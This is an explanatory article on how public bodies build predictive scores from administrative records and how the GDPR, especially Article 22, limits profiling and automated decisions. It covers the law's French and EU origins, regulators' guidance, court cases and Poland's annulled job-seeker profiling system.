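# Profiling people from government records and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions

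## Government records, predictive scores and the basic terms of data protection law

Governments keep records on nearly all their residents. Tax offices hold returns and wage statements, employment services hold job-seeker files, and hospitals, schools and municipal registries hold much of the rest. Records that a public body collects to do its own work are usually called administrative data. An office can use ordinary statistical software to turn a person's records into a predictive score, a number or category that estimates a future event or an unknown trait. An employment service might estimate whether a newly registered job seeker will still be out of work in a year, and a benefits office might estimate whether a claim is false.

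The main European law on such scores is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It classes such scoring as profiling, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, Wolswinkel (2022) gathered reports from 24 member states of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, and found little administrative legislation specifically on automated decisions, partly because data protection law already dominated the field.

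### Records that nobody volunteered

People enter government records because the law requires it or because they need something from the state. A parent who wants child benefit, for example, has to report the child, the address and often the household's income. The resulting files cover whole populations, including people who would never answer a survey, and may go back decades, which makes them valuable to researchers. Recital 157 of the GDPR (the recitals are its explanatory preamble) describes linked registers as a source of knowledge about how unemployment and education relate to other conditions of life over long periods. The same completeness makes the files attractive for predictive scoring.

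Linking a person's records across offices is difficult because two offices may spell a name differently, and people change their names and addresses. A national identity number removes most of the difficulty, because several offices file the same person under the same number. A program matches the rows that share a number and combines wages from the tax file, spells of unemployment from the employment service and sick leave from the insurer into one row per person, which no single office had before.

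Article 87 of the GDPR leaves the conditions for using national identification numbers largely to each country, provided there are safeguards. Under Recital 31, when a tax or customs office asks another body for data in a particular inquiry, it should do so in writing, with reasons and only occasionally, and the request should not lead to "the interconnection of filing systems".

### How an office makes a score

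Suppose an employment office wants to know which newly registered people are likely to stay out of work for more than a year. It starts with people who registered some years ago, whose outcomes it knows, and collects what was on file about them on the day they registered. A program then fits a model by searching for the weights that bring a formula's estimates as close as possible to the known outcomes. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the program adds the weights that apply to a person to a starting value. If the sum is z, the estimated probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the starting value is −1.5 and the weights are 0.9 for anyone over fifty, 1.1 for anyone with a long earlier spell of unemployment, and −0.6 for anyone with a vocational qualification.

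Suppose a woman of 54 registers. She has both the earlier spell and the qualification, so her sum is −0.1 and her score is about 48%, just below the cut-off if the office has set it at 50%. If her certificate had never reached the register, her sum would be 0.5 and her score 62%, above the cut-off. *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, by the Estonian lawyers Mikiver and Siitam, gives one reason people need to be able to check their own records, which is that an error in the source data can be carried into later procedures and affect how an office assesses someone.

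Someone has to choose the cut-off, because the data do not determine it. The office might test the model on 1,000 old files, 300 of which belong to people who did stay out of work. At a cut-off of 50%, the model flags 250 people, 175 correctly and 75 wrongly, and misses 125. At 35%, it flags 400 people, 230 correctly and 170 wrongly, and misses 70. Whoever chooses must decide which mistake is worse, and that depends on the last step, the action. The office may give flagged people an expensive course, or it may refuse them the course because it thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Austria's employment service built a system called AMAS to score job seekers' chances, and the dispute over it was partly about what followed from the score.

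Even an accurate model predicts only how often an outcome will occur in a group. If 100 people score 62%, about 62 of them will stay out of work, but the model cannot identify which ones. Wolswinkel cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's objection that machine learning sorts people by shared characteristics, whereas administrative decisions should take account of the particular person. Caseworkers also generalise from past clients, but a client can tell a caseworker something that is not on file.

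Much government computing involves no prediction. A program that calculates a pension from years of contributions applies a rule that somebody wrote down, whereas a fitted model can use weights that nobody chose in advance. Finding a fact also differs from estimating one. Mikiver and Siitam mention that the French tax authority used AI in 2022 to uncover undeclared private swimming pools, which an inspector can confirm by visiting. Estonia's tax authority hoped to build a model that would estimate how likely it is that an employer has paid "envelope wages", meaning undeclared cash. Its score would indicate the strength of a suspicion without establishing that the employer had done so.

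### What the law calls these things

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales* (Barbey, 2022), a commentary on a Latvian case about car advertisements, explains that the definition covers even a vehicle's 17-character chassis number, because it can be used to trace the car's successive owners. A score attached to a named job seeker is therefore also personal data, as is every row in the linked file used to produce it.

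Researchers often replace the identity number with a code and store the key elsewhere. Under the GDPR, the resulting pseudonymised data are still personal data, since anyone with the key can reverse the coding. Only anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person, fall outside the law. This standard is hard to meet for linked registers, because a row with someone's birth year, municipality, employers and hospital stays may point to one individual even without a name. Recital 26 lists "singling out" as a way of identifying people.

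The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data is processed. If an employment office orders a scoring system and a private firm runs it on the office's behalf, the office remains the controller and the firm is a processor.

Article 9 gives extra protection to special-category data, prohibiting their processing unless an exception applies. These are data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Nearly all the exceptions a public body is likely to need (social security law, substantial public interest, the running of health and social care, research and statistics) require a supporting provision in EU or national law. Health data are defined broadly and, under Recital 35, include a number assigned to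 identify a patient for health purposes, so the key that links two registers can itself be health data.

Each EU country has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that handles complaints and can order a controller to limit or stop its processing. For breaches of the basic principles, it can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more. Article 83(7) lets each country decide whether and to what extent its own public bodies, such as ministries, can be fined.

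### A task set by law instead of consent

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, which must be one of the six grounds in Article 6. To use special-category data, the controller also needs an exception under Article 9. Mikiver and Siitam note that the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applies the two requirements cumulatively.

Private companies can often rely on consent or on their "legitimate interests", but these grounds are of little use to governments. Consent must be free, and under Recital 43 of the GDPR this is unlikely where the controller is a public authority and there is a clear imbalance of power. A job seeker who must tick a box to receive benefits has no real choice. People can also withdraw consent at any time, which would leave a public register incomplete. Article 6 bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they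 perform their tasks, because the legislature is supposed to give them their powers.

Most public bodies therefore rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority. EU or national law must provide the basis for that task. The GDPR is much less clear about how detailed that law must be. Recital 45 does not require a separate statute for each operation, and Recital 41 does not always require an act of parliament, but the rule must be clear and precise, and the people it affects must be able to foresee how it will apply to them.

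Mikiver and Siitam think that general powers are not enough to justify mass screening. Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority process whatever personal data a proceeding requires, but they think this does not allow it to search everyone's records for people worth watching. They contrast the Act with a clause in Estonia's tax legislation that lists the kinds of data the tax authority may request and specifies risk analysis as the purpose.

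Reusing records can also breach the principle of purpose limitation, under which a controller collects data for a specified purpose and may not go on to process them in a way incompatible with it. A job-seeker file exists for paying benefits and finding vacancies, and the person in it may not expect it to be used in a fraud model. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes and the possible consequences for the people concerned. National law can also authorise a new purpose outright, though commentators disagree about which paragraph of Article 6 gives states that power. Mikiver and Siitam endorse the Estonian justice ministry's view, set out in an analysis that Mikiver wrote, that a state may do this if the new purpose is among the public objectives listed in Article 23(1) and the law is proportionate.

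### Training, testing and use

Moving from old files to action involves three stages with different legal consequences. All three are processing, and each needs a legal basis if the data are personal.

Training uses past records to find the weights. The result is ordinarily a formula about people in general, so training looks like statistics, which the GDPR treats leniently. Under Article 5, further processing for research or statistics is not incompatible with the original purpose if the Article 89 safeguards are in place. However, under Recital 162, a purpose is statistical only if nobody uses the results or the personal data to support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person".

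Testing a model on stored records is hard to classify, and the GDPR has no separate rule for this stage. The analyst sets aside some old files, uses the model to score each one and compares the scores with what happened. This is arguably profiling, because every score is an estimate about a real person, but the test changes no one's benefits and no caseworker sees the scores.

Use begins when the office computes a score for a current client and acts on it. The purpose is then no longer statistical, and under Article 89(4) the relaxed rules for research do not cover any other purpose that the same processing serves. A trial in which caseworkers see current clients' scores counts as use, even if the office calls it research. Article 22 may then also apply, depending on how much of the decision a human actually makes. Wolswinkel distinguishes "determinative" systems, which decide alone, from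 "supportive" ones, which inform an official, but concedes that the line is somewhat artificial because an official who lacks time or expertise may simply follow the system's output.

### Tax offices, police forces and the edge of the GDPR

A separate EU law, Directive 2016/680, governs personal data in criminal justice. *Protection of personal data* (2024), a digest of case law from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives 6 May 2018 as the date the directive began to apply and 25 May 2018 as the date for the GDPR. Under Article 2(2)(d), the GDPR does not apply when a "competent authority" processes personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to execute penalties. The GDPR still covers processing for any other duties a police force has, such as an administrative task unconnected with crime.

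The Court considered how this applies to a tax office looking for fraud in Case C-175/20, decided on 24 February 2022. A Latvian company ran a website for classified advertisements, and the national tax authority wanted data on everyone who advertised a car there. According to Barbey, advertisers had to supply details such as a name, a telephone number, the chassis number and the price. The authority had once had access to these data, but the company ended that access and then refused a request that had no end date, arguing that the request was disproportionate. The authority wanted either direct access or new data every month. It relied on a provision of Latvian tax law that required advertising sites to provide, on request, the information they held about taxable advertisers.

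The Court rejected the Latvian authorities' view that the GDPR did not apply to the tax administration at all. It reads exceptions to the GDPR narrowly, and it did not accept that the tax authority was a "competent authority" under the directive. The request concerned every advertiser and had no connection with any criminal case. The possibility that some of the data might later be used in a prosecution did not change the Court's conclusion.

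The Court was more favourable to the tax authority on the request itself. Collecting tax and fighting fraud are tasks in the public interest, and the GDPR does not in principle stop a tax office from demanding data from a website (Wahl, 2022, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*). The demand must still be necessary for its specific purpose and must not cover a longer period than that purpose strictly requires. An open-ended request is not automatically excessive, but the authority must justify it. The Court left the Latvian judges to apply these tests.

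Latvia could have passed a law under Article 23 to restrict some of these duties for the sake of tax collection, but had not. According to Mikiver and Siitam, Germany has used that kind of power to keep details of its tax risk-scoring secret.

Commentators read the judgment as applying well beyond tax, and its reasoning applies at least as well to a welfare office, since paying benefits is even further removed from prosecuting crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled similarly in other cases. In Case C-439/19, it held that the Latvian body that disclosed drivers' penalty points was not acting as a competent authority either. In Case C-33/22, about an Austrian parliamentary committee that had published a witness's name, it held that an activity is not exempt from the GDPR merely because it is characteristic of the state.

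C-175/20 concerned only the collection of data, so the Court did not consider what the tax authority might do with millions of advertisements once it had them, or whether it could score the sellers. Mikiver and Siitam would fill this gap with the case law on telephone and internet surveillance, which requires detailed legislation, and they point out that the Court itself cited two surveillance judgments. The analogy is suggestive but incomplete, as they partly admit. Criminal proceedings generally intrude further into a person's life than administrative ones, and the Court's tolerance of an open-ended request may mean that the standard for tax offices is milder. They would in any case reserve mass screening for weighty interests. Searching aerial photographs for fences that breach fire-safety rules protects lives and property, but in their view a search for unmown lawns would not justify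 monitoring everyone.

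## How Europe came to restrict automated decisions, 1978 to 2018

European legislators began to restrict automated judgements about people long before the GDPR. Its Article 22 derives from a French act of 1978 through an EU directive of 1995, and much of the article's awkward wording comes from those two laws.

### The French act of 1978

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link files on French residents through their national identity numbers. The health ministry was also setting up GAMIN, a computer system for processing children's health certificates. It had described the system to prefects in a circular of June 1973. The article *Le système GAMIN* discusses whether this was a technocratic error or a first step towards files on everyone.

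The French Parliament passed an act on computing, files and freedoms, dated 6 January 1978. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains the predecessor of the GDPR's Article 22. Article 2 of the act covered decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public offices and private organisations could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for the decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

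The word "sole" was a large concession to administrators. An official could lean heavily on a profile so long as something else counted too.

The act also put state files under the supervision of a new regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Unless the matter required a statute, a ministry that wanted to process data on named people had to ask CNIL for a reasoned opinion and then issue a regulation. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only with the approval of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Any use of the national identity register also required a decree and CNIL's opinion. According to CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980), CNIL took office on 5 December 1978 and the act came fully into force on 1 January 1980.

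CNIL worried about misplaced trust in computers as well as about secret files. In its *6e rapport annuel 1985* (1985), it described science as a new kind of power and feared that people would believe a result was true because it was scientific, mathematical and automatic. Its *10e rapport annuel 1989* (1989) called for the greatest vigilance about attempts to select university students through Minitel, the French online terminal network, and about the use of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) in recruitment. The same worry applies to scores from government records, because an official who would question a colleague's hunch about a job seeker may accept a printed score of 62%.

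### The 1995 directive

Besides France, only Portugal and Spain had comparable provisions before 1995, according to Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000). The European Commission nevertheless adopted the French wording almost unchanged in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, but left out the stricter rule for courts.

The Commission gave two reasons, which Bygrave quotes. In 1990 it argued that people should be able to take part in important decisions about them, and that they cannot when an institution decides solely from their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that the output of sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

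These concerns call for different remedies. A person has no voice in a fully automated decision, even if the computer is always right, and a rule against such decisions addresses that problem directly. The rule does much less about the danger that a human who signs the decision will defer to the computer.

Article 15 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995) required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that produced legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that were based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. It had exceptions for contracts, if the person got what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, and for decisions authorised by a law that protected the person's interests.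 Article 12 also let people ask about the logic involved.

States had to write their own laws to carry out the directive, and those laws differed. Bygrave reports that Norway gave people a right they could exercise, while Belgium prohibited the decisions. He compared Article 15 to a house of cards because the right applied only if every one of its conditions was met. He also expected it to matter more for companies than for governments, at least in countries where people already had broad rights to appeal against official decisions.

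The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. It added explicit consent as an exception, a right to human intervention and a separate limit for sensitive data. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a 2017 chapter by Mendoza and Bygrave, argues that Article 22 is on its face stronger than Article 15. France kept part of its older approach. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) proposed that courts could not base an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated evaluation of their personality, and that other decisions could not be based solely on such processing. A National Assembly committee adopted it in April 2018.

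### What counts as profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as any form of automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual. Its examples are analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. A score that estimates someone's risk of long-term unemployment or benefit fraud easily fits this definition.

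The main official guide to these provisions is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often cited as WP251. The Working Party, an advisory body of the national supervisory authorities, adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018 after a public consultation. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. The guidelines carry weight with regulators but do not bind courts.

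According to the Article 29 Working Party, "evaluate" implies some assessment or judgement about a person. An office profiles its clients if it uses their age and sex to estimate each one's chance of finding work, but not if it sorts them by age and sex only to get an overall count, because then it draws no conclusion about any individual. The estimate is still profiling if a human takes part, since Article 4(4) refers to "any form of automated processing" and does not contain the word "solely".

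The Working Party also borrows the Council of Europe's description of profiling, which has separate stages for collecting data, finding correlations and applying them to an individual. It expects controllers to comply with the GDPR at every stage. This is a little hard to reconcile with treating model training as statistics, since the search for correlations happens during training.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only automated decisions, and profiling is lawful if it has a legal basis and respects the regulation's general principles. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank, in its comments on the draft guidelines called profiling and automated decision-making "two related but distinct activities".

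### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing ...". This right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The 1995 directive required an evaluation of personal aspects, but it is unclear whether Article 22 still does. The Working Party thinks a decision can be automated without profiling, as when a speeding fine is based purely on camera evidence. If the amount also depends on the driver's habits over time, the decision involves profiling. Thomas Helbing, a German lawyer, argues in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that some minimal evaluation is still necessary, so a door that opens when a fingerprint matches falls outside the rule. Simple if-then programs can still fall within it.

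This question matters to benefit offices because much of their automation is arithmetic. Bygrave thought it was not obvious whether the old directive covered an automated pension decision based only on income and assets, though he found solid grounds for including it. The GDPR strengthens that case by listing "economic situation" among the personal aspects in Article 4(4).

The GDPR does not define a decision either. In Bygrave's view, a decision must bind its maker at least to the extent that the maker is likely to act on it, and an organisation cannot escape the rule by calling the output advice. Helbing describes a decision as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world, which excludes a mere recommendation. On Helbing's view, a score shown to a caseworker only prepares a decision. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the SCHUFA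 case in 2023 that a score can itself be a decision if the later action draws strongly on it.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include granting or denying child or housing benefit, refusing entry to a country and denying citizenship. Most final decisions by a welfare office therefore meet this condition.

Other effects must be "similarly" significant, a word the 1995 directive did not contain. The Working Party looks for decisions that could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. It mentions access to health services and university admissions. It is less clear whether a score that selects benefit claims for inspection qualifies, because selection alone changes nobody's entitlement. Helbing thinks automated pre-selection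 usually falls below the threshold, although he has job applications in mind. An inspection that suspends someone's only income for weeks could well exceed it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the limits cover favourable decisions. The Commission's 1992 draft covered only adverse ones, but the final directive omitted that restriction. Bygrave still thought the directive didn't cover purely beneficial decisions, and Helbing takes the same view of the GDPR where a system grants a request in full. The Working Party's reference to "entitlement to" a benefit suggests that favourable decisions are covered. If Helbing is right, an office can let a computer approve straightforward claims and send any that might be refused to an official.

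### How much human involvement is enough

An office could get around the rule by having someone click "approve" after every automated result. The Commission had foreseen this in 1992. It gave the example of an employer who rejects a job seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test, and insisted that "human judgement must have its place". Bygrave accordingly read "solely" to cover decisions that a person formally makes but has no real influence over.

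The Working Party adopted much the same test. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". A decision remains solely automated if an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its impact assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage.

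Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, supported the rule against fabricated human involvement but asked for a clearer line between a human decision that uses a profile and a solely automated one. The draft's example of a solely automated decision was an online loan that an algorithm decides "without any meaningful human input". The final version changed this phrase to "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Because of the word "prior", a public office does not turn an automated refusal into a human decision by correcting it on appeal, though the appeal may be a valuable safeguard.

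Helbing adds that a caseworker must have room for judgement and must use it. Scanning documents, checking random samples or removing obviously implausible results is not enough. A high rate of agreement with the computer suggests rubber-stamping but does not prove it. The test is whether the caseworker had the time and competence to review the case and did so. He suggests requiring caseworkers to give reasons when they follow the system's proposal.

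*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), the Future of Privacy Forum's review of more than 70 court rulings, regulatory decisions and other official documents, found that courts and regulators increasingly examine the whole organisation, including reporting lines and staff training. They need to because the Working Party did not set a minimum time for human review or say how often reviewers should be expected to disagree with the software. The same software could therefore fall under Article 22 in one office but not in another.

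### Exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An office also needs a legal basis under Article 6.

The exception for decisions authorised by law is the most useful one for governments. Consent is rarely freely given when someone depends on a benefit. According to Helbing, the contract exception can cover contracts under public law, but not obligations that arise directly from statute.

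When a controller relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let people at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Working Party wants the reviewer to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new the person supplies. The reviewer may still confirm the result.

Recital 71 goes further, mentioning an explanation of the decision, sound statistical procedures, correction of inaccuracies and protection against discrimination. It also states that automated decisions "should not concern a child". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves. Because the ban on decisions about children appears only in the recital, the Working Party does not treat it as absolute. It recommends that controllers generally not rely on the exceptions to make automated decisions about children,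 but accepts that protecting a child's welfare may sometimes justify doing so.

Article 22(4) further limits decisions that use the special categories of data in Article 9, such as health and ethnic origin. Even where an exception applies, the decision may be based on these data only if the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under a proportionate law. Suitable safeguards must also be in place.

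Article 22(4) permits less than Article 9. A benefits office may lawfully keep disability records under the exception for social security law, but it must also satisfy Article 22(4) before basing a solely automated decision on them. The limit also covers inferred data. The Working Party explains that a controller can create special-category data by combining ordinary facts, for example by inferring someone's health from food purchases. Helbing thinks the limit applies to a whole dataset when its sensitive and ordinary parts cannot be separated.

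### Three uses of profiling and the duties that follow

The Working Party distinguishes general profiling, decisions based on profiling, and solely automated decisions with serious effects. Its example of profiling without a decision is a local doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The profile may be statistically correct even if the patient never falls ill, but the patient can still add a statement to the file, based for instance on a more detailed examination elsewhere.

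Profiling supports a human decision when an employment caseworker looks at a job seeker's score, interviews her and then decides whether to offer her a course. The 54-year-old woman in the earlier example could mention the vocational certificate that was missing from the register, and the caseworker could disregard the score.

Geburczyk (2021) reports in *Digitizing the Public Administration and Safeguarding Individual Rights* that an algorithmic system at Poland's Social Insurance Institution generates, on its own, decisions on the adjustment of benefits. These decisions confirm calculations and involve no prediction about the recipient, so a lawyer who thinks Article 22 requires some evaluation of the person might exclude them. On the Working Party's reading, Article 22 can cover decisions made without profiling.

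| Duty | Profiling without a decision | Profiling that supports a human decision | Decision by the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the processing | Required | Required | Required |
| Information about the profiling and its purpose | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Required if the system profiles, with exceptions |
| Access to the data used and any resulting profile | On request | On request | On request |
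| Right to object | If the basis is a public task | If the basis is a public task | If the basis is a public task |
| Impact assessment | If high risk is likely | Required for systematic, extensive evaluation with serious effects | Required for systematic, extensive evaluation with serious effects |
| Information about the logic and consequences | Good practice | Good practice | Required |
| An exception under Article 22(2), with safeguards | Not needed | Not needed | Required |

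The GDPR sets out the right to object in Article 21, which is in the same section as Article 22, titled *Right to object and automated individual decision-making*. The right applies when the legal basis is a public task or legitimate interests. A person can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the office must then stop the profiling unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. The right does not apply when the legal basis is an obligation under Article 6(1)(c), such as a statute that requires the office to profile.

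Earlier versions of the right to object were weaker. Under the French act, the regulation that set up a government file could exclude objections. The 1995 directive required the person to show compelling grounds and let national law remove the right. The GDPR puts that burden on the controller, although states can still restrict the right under Article 23. The Working Party suggests that predicting the spread of a contagious disease might be compelling enough. It would be harder for an office to argue that saving caseworkers' time is.

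Article 13 sets out what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them directly, and Article 14 applies when it obtains the data elsewhere, as an office usually does when it links registers. If the office will base a decision on a profile, the Working Party expects it to disclose both the profiling and the decision. But under Article 14(5)(c), an office need not inform people if a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects their legitimate interests. Someone may therefore hear nothing when two offices exchange records under a statute.

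Article 15 still entitles people to obtain, on request, the data that went into a profile and, according to the Working Party, the profile itself and the categories in which the controller has placed them. For decisions under Article 22, the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences. The Working Party recommends describing the criteria and their general weight, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. It did not think Article 15 required an explanation of a particular decision, but Privacy Laws & Business (2025) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union has since required controllers to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data.

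### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Suppose a benefits office lets a computer refuse 10,000 claims a year. If Article 22 prohibits such decisions, each refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. If it only gives people a right that they must invoke, the office may issue all the refusals and give a human review to those who ask for one, though many will not know that they can ask.

The wording favours the second reading. Article 22 refers to a "right" and appears in the chapter on individuals' rights, and Article 12(2) groups it with rights that people exercise by making a request. By contrast, Directive 2016/680, which the same legislature adopted on the same day, expressly requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions unless a law authorises them.

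The Working Party nevertheless reads Article 22 as a general prohibition. It points out that some rights in the same chapter, such as the right to information, impose duties even when nobody makes a request. Recital 71 states that automated decisions "should be allowed" in exceptional cases, which implies that they are not allowed otherwise. The Working Party also argues that the consent exception would make no sense if Article 22 were a right to object, since nobody can object and consent to the same processing. This last argument is weak because consent could mean giving up the right to object.

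Its argument from the safeguards is better. If Article 22 were only a right to demand a human decision, the exceptions for contracts and consent would achieve very little, because they would remove that right and Article 22(3) would immediately restore human intervention. Helbing adds the practical reason that companies could otherwise profit from people's ignorance of their rights.

Regulators have followed the Working Party, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, tells readers both that they have a "right" and that automated processing is "permitted only" under the three exceptions. The SCHUFA ruling also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it. The European Commission proposed new wording for the article in November 2025.

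### What an authorising law must contain

If Article 22 is a prohibition, a government that wants to make decisions by computer alone will usually need a law under Article 22(2)(b). The law must apply to the office concerned, authorise the automated decision and lay down suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Recital 71 requires the authorisation to be express and mentions uses such as monitoring fraud and tax evasion. A general power to pay benefits may be a legal basis for processing data, but it does not expressly allow the office to make decisions without human involvement.

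Helbing thinks the authorisation does not have to be an act of parliament. Other binding legislation can be enough, but an internal administrative instruction cannot, because the people it affects could not foresee how it would be applied. If the decision is based on sensitive data, the law must also meet the conditions of Article 22(4).

The GDPR does not specify which safeguards are "suitable", and the minimum list in Article 22(3) applies only to decisions based on a contract or consent, so on a literal reading a state could choose other safeguards. Geburczyk argues that national safeguards must be at least equivalent to that list, because the GDPR is meant to give people the same level of protection in every member state. The Working Party likewise expects people to have a way to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Ordinary administrative law may already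 provide more. According to Geburczyk, Poland's code of administrative procedure requires authorities to hear the parties before deciding and to give the factual and legal reasons for each decision.

Rudolf and Kovač, writing mainly about Slovenia in Kovač and Rozsnyai's *Digitalisation and Legal Remedies in Administrative Procedures* (2024), find that the principles of administrative procedure and the rules on automation apply side by side without real integration.

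Germany's procedural codes provide for automated decisions in § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, § 31a of Book X of the Social Code and § 155(4) of the Fiscal Code. Helbing explains that an authority may fully automate a decision only where the law leaves it no discretion and no margin of appraisal. If a student's grant depends on whether repayment or a deduction would cause "undue hardship", for example, a person must make that judgement, although a computer may help prepare it. Even in an automated procedure, the authority must consider relevant information that the individual supplies.

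These conditions suit a tax assessment in which the law fixes the amount once the facts are known. They rarely allow a decision based on a predictive score alone, because offices mostly want predictions where the law gives them a choice, such as whom to give a training place or whose claim to inspect.

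## The first government scores stopped by courts and regulators, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, two courts and a regulator ruled against four government systems for sorting people, one in Poland and three in the Netherlands. All the rulings were based on rules other than Article 22, although opponents had raised it in two of the cases.

### Poland's three profiles

Before 2014, staff in Polish job centres chose help for each unemployed person individually, and most people qualified for nearly everything on offer. A 2014 amendment to the employment act divided the help into three packages, called profiles, and limited each person to the help in their own profile. The most detailed account of the system is in the judgment that ended it, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny).

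Profile I was for people close to finding work and offered mainly job placement. Profile II gave access to most services, including training and careers advice. Profile III offered group counselling, workshops and supported employment. It was meant for people at risk of social exclusion, but also for people the office believed were working off the books and not interested in a job.

A 24-item questionnaire determined the profile. The software filled in the first eight answers from registration data, such as age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. An adviser asked the other questions in an interview and matched each answer to an option on a fixed list. One question asked whether the person would prefer unemployment or a job at the minimum wage. The software gave the answers between 0 and 8 points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work. Low education,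 long unemployment, making no independent effort to find work and registering in order to claim social assistance earned the most points. Using a points table like this still counts as profiling, even though it is simpler than a fitted statistical model.

In the first two years, about 70% of people were assigned to profile II, about 30% to profile III and very few to profile I. Advisers could override the computer's decision but had to justify this in detail, and the frequency of overrides varied widely between job centres.

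The labour ministry kept the questionnaire and its handbook secret so that people would not learn which answers to give. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, went to court to obtain them and published them online. In the ministry's own survey of job centre staff, almost 45% thought that profiling did not help to direct assistance better, and almost 35% found it useful.

One man complained that the answers on his form were the adviser's, not his own, and refused to cooperate further. He lost his unemployed status, and in 2015 an administrative court in Poznań ruled against him after examining a printout of the questionnaire and a recording of the interview.

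### A missing statute

Poland's ombudsman challenged the system before the Tribunal in December 2016, arguing mainly that people had no separate way to appeal against their profile and that parliament had left the rules on personal data to a minister.

The Tribunal rejected the first complaint. It accepted that profiling was more than a technical step, because turning answers into points involves assessing a person. But in its view a profile did not finally settle anyone's rights. The profile excluded some forms of help without guaranteeing any of the others, and people could contest it later when appealing against a refusal of help or the loss of their status. This reasoning concerned the Polish constitution, not the GDPR, but it fits poorly with the later SCHUFA ruling, because someone in profile III who applied for help reserved for profile II could expect a refusal based on the profile.

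The second complaint succeeded. Under Article 51 of the constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must set out the principles and procedure for collecting it. The employment act specified who took part in profiling, when it happened and what help followed, but not which data the office could collect or how it would turn them into a profile. A ministerial regulation listed the factors in general terms, and the unpublished questionnaire and handbook contained the questions and points.

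The act's only guidance to the minister was to bear in mind "increasing the unemployed person's chances on the labour market". The Tribunal pointed out that nobody could tell from this whether the minister might add questions about appearance, race or religion, which also affect a person's chances of being hired. The minister replied that job centres needed the data to give effective help and had collected most of it for years, although most of the questions about readiness to work were new. The Tribunal answered that efficiency is not among the constitution's grounds for restricting this right and that an old practice can still be unconstitutional.

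According to *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, Article 26a of Poland's old data protection act already prohibited, with some exceptions, final decisions in a person's case made solely through computer operations on personal data. In January 2018 the country's data protection inspector told the Tribunal that the employment act did not rule out such decisions, provided none of the necessary safeguards and would be incompatible with Article 22 of the GDPR. The Tribunal summarised this objection but did not rule on it. To do so, it would have had to decide how much weight to give the adviser's power to override the computer.

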